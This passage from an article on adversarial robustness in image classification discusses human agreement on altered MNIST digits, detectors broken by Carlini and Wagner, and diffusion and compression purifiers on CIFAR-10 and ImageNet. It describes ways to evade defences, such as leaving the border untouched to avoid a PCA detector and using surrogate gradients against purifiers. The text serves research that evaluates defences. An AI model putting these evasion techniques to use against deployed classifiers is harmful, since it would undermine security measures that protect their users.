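| Classifier | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 0% | 8% |
| PGD-trained at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

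The two most robust classifiers in ℓ∞ did worst. Binary ABS had kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at ε = 0.4, but it misclassified 92% of these images. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a classifier's prediction. The percentages come from few images, and even the undefended network misclassified most of those at 0.3.

The problem also affects certified accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tested another group's network, which had a proven accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On 100 images that their program altered at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people chose only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On 50 images altered by hand, it matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when people see a different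 digit.

At ε = 0.3, the TAPS network of Mao and colleagues provably keeps the right label on at least 93.95% of the test digits. If 21% of digits can be turned into another digit within that budget, the two groups must overlap by at least 15% of the test set. On those digits, the network is certain to keep the original label even after the digit has changed, so its worst-case accuracy by human judgement is at most 85%. This calculation is rough, as the 21% comes from 100 digits and has a standard error of about four points.

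Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can be so robust and still classify the test set correctly because some features in MNIST predict the label but have little to do with what makes a digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Because the pixels are nearly black or white, changing them by 0.4 hardly affects the count. A network can therefore use it to pass a robustness test, although a person would never identify an 8 that way.

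Among networks trained on PGD examples at budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger budgets agreed less often with people about the altered digits. Even networks trained at budgets below ε = 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained this way at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

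At ε = 0.4, a person with an image editor can change the correct label of almost nine in ten digits, so high robust accuracy at that budget is hardly desirable. At ε = 0.3, the original label remains right for most digits, though a few points of extra accuracy may come from a model ignoring strokes that people can see. The study didn't measure how people read digits altered at ε = 0.1.

### The 2017 warning about MNIST

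After breaking ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, Carlini and Wagner warned against testing defences only on MNIST. They found that detectors tested only on MNIST usually failed on CIFAR-10 in one of three ways. Some didn't allow an accurate classifier, some couldn't detect even FGSM, and the rest were weaker against attack than other defences.

One detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. On MNIST, adversarial examples had much larger weights on the last patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image. Each digit is surrounded by a black border, and the top two rows of pixels are entirely black in 99.9% of images. The last 74 patterns describe almost only this border, which the attacks had brightened. An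 attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, clean and adversarial images showed no detectable difference.

MagNet's detectors might benefit from the same quirk. An autoencoder trained on MNIST should output a black border, so brightening the border of an input would increase the reconstruction error.

Another detector compared an image's values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, and rejected images whose values were unusual for that class. On MNIST, it detected even Carlini-Wagner examples if the attack didn't take the detector into account. An attacker who knew about it could still succeed, but needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.81 instead of 2.05. On CIFAR-10, the detector gave no added protection. In 80% of cases, an ordinary Carlini-Wagner example had values more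 typical of its new class than the original image's values were of its own class.

Some MNIST results did carry over to CIFAR-10. One detector randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answer varied. Attacks had to make changes 85% larger on MNIST and 95% larger on CIFAR-10 to evade it. But undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers fail under such small changes that even the larger ones often left the pictures looking the same as the originals. A similar percentage gain can therefore mean much less protection on photographs.

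### Diffusion purifiers on photographs

Most recent purifiers rely on a diffusion model, which developers train to remove random noise from images. The purifier first adds noise to the incoming image,

y = x + δ + σn

where δ is the attacker's change, n is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. The model then removes the noise in a series of small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The hope is that the noise will drown out δ and that the model will restore an ordinary image without it.

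Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the picture's content, so the model may turn a cat into a dog. Even strong noise doesn't completely hide the attack. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow a change of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, to each of an image's 3,072 colour values. Noise with σ = 0.25 is eight times as large at each value. But the whole change can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is about seven times the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the change. The result therefore depends largely on whether the denoising steps remove the change that remains.

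Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, add more noise to the frequencies where attacks tend to concentrate, usually those of fine detail. They compared their purifier with others and with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DIAT and MeanSparse are two of the adversarially trained networks, and DiffPure is the purifier from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. PGD took ten steps, and both PGD and BPDA averaged ten random runs per gradient:

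| Defence | Type | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.73% | 2.15% | 0.00% | 0.78% |
| DIAT | Adversarial training | 92.69% | 71.38% | 70.53% | 69.76% |
| MeanSparse | Adversarial training | 92.98% | 74.02% | 68.85% | 72.87% |
| DiffPure | Purification | 86.52% | 85.55% | 85.35% | 84.96% |
| MANI-Pure | Purification | 94.14% | 91.02% | 92.19% | 88.67% |

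In Huang and colleagues' table, MANI-Pure appears to beat adversarial training by almost 20 points. This is weak evidence that purification has overtaken adversarial training, because there are signs that the attacks overstated MANI-Pure's robustness. AutoAttack was weaker than ten-step PGD against MANI-Pure but stronger than PGD against both adversarially trained networks. BPDA was stronger than PGD, even though it only approximates the gradient. DiffPure lost only one point under PGD, although *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* had already shown that such results depend heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient. Huang and colleagues also used only 512 images, which gives a standard error of more than one point.

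On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they report 68.90% for MANI-Pure under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.23% for its own purifier, also under AutoAttack at that budget, and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The two figures don't show which purifier is better, because the classifiers and attack details differ.

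NADD adds much more noise than earlier purifiers. To keep the picture recognisable, it pulls the image during denoising towards a random point a set distance from the input. A result too close to the input could reproduce the attack, while one too far away could show something else. Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD with 20 random runs per gradient, and chose a diffusion model with few enough steps for an attacker to compute the full gradient. They also warn that one popular approximation of the gradient overstates robustness. They suggest that more noise helps partly by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model, so some of the advantage could disappear under an attack that averages more runs.

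Other designs don't rely on diffusion alone. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Attacks disturb the way such a network relates the patches to one another, and the purifier adjusts the image to reduce this disturbance. APuDAE similarly adjusts the image to lower its reconstruction error.

### Compression as a purifier

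Compressing and restoring an image also discards fine detail, including some of an attacker's changes. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked several such purifiers on ImageNet. One of them, Hyperprior, is a clear case of gradient masking. At ε = 4/255, it kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD, about the same as on clean images. Accuracy fell to 0.98% when the attack instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate the purifier, a form of BPDA.

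Another purifier, CRDR, has a setting for how realistic the restored images look. At high realism it adds plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original. Under the strongest ten-step attack that Räber and colleagues tried, accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 16.30% with low realism and 34.50% with high realism. They conclude that realism makes purifiers harder to attack.

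More steps lowered both figures considerably. These are the results for white-box PGD on 5,000 images at the same budget:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The advantage of realism remains under longer attacks, but a ten-step attack overstates accuracy by a factor of nearly two. This matters for the comparison with other defences, which uses ten-step PGD throughout. CRDR has 35.88% accuracy, the diffusion purifiers from 2022 and 2023 have 38.71% and 42.15%, and two adversarially trained networks have 33.20% and 28.04%. All figures except CRDR's were copied from an earlier paper. With more steps, CRDR would fall well below the adversarially trained networks' ten-step figures, although longer attacks might lower those too.

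Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers from RobustBench. Accuracy fell with all eleven, so this purifier, at least, does not improve a network that is already robust.

They suggest that perfectly realistic reconstruction would be an ideal defence, since it would return every input to the set of natural images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits within the range of Defense-GAN's generator, which is a strong reason to doubt this. Realistic reconstruction can limit the attacker to natural-looking images, but the classifier must still label all of them correctly.

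None of these four papers on recent purifiers reports results on MNIST. Räber et al. used ImageNet, Huang et al. and Nguyen et al. used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Dou et al. added two other sets of colour images. Their results therefore can't be compared with those for MagNet, Defense-GAN or the PGD-trained MNIST networks.
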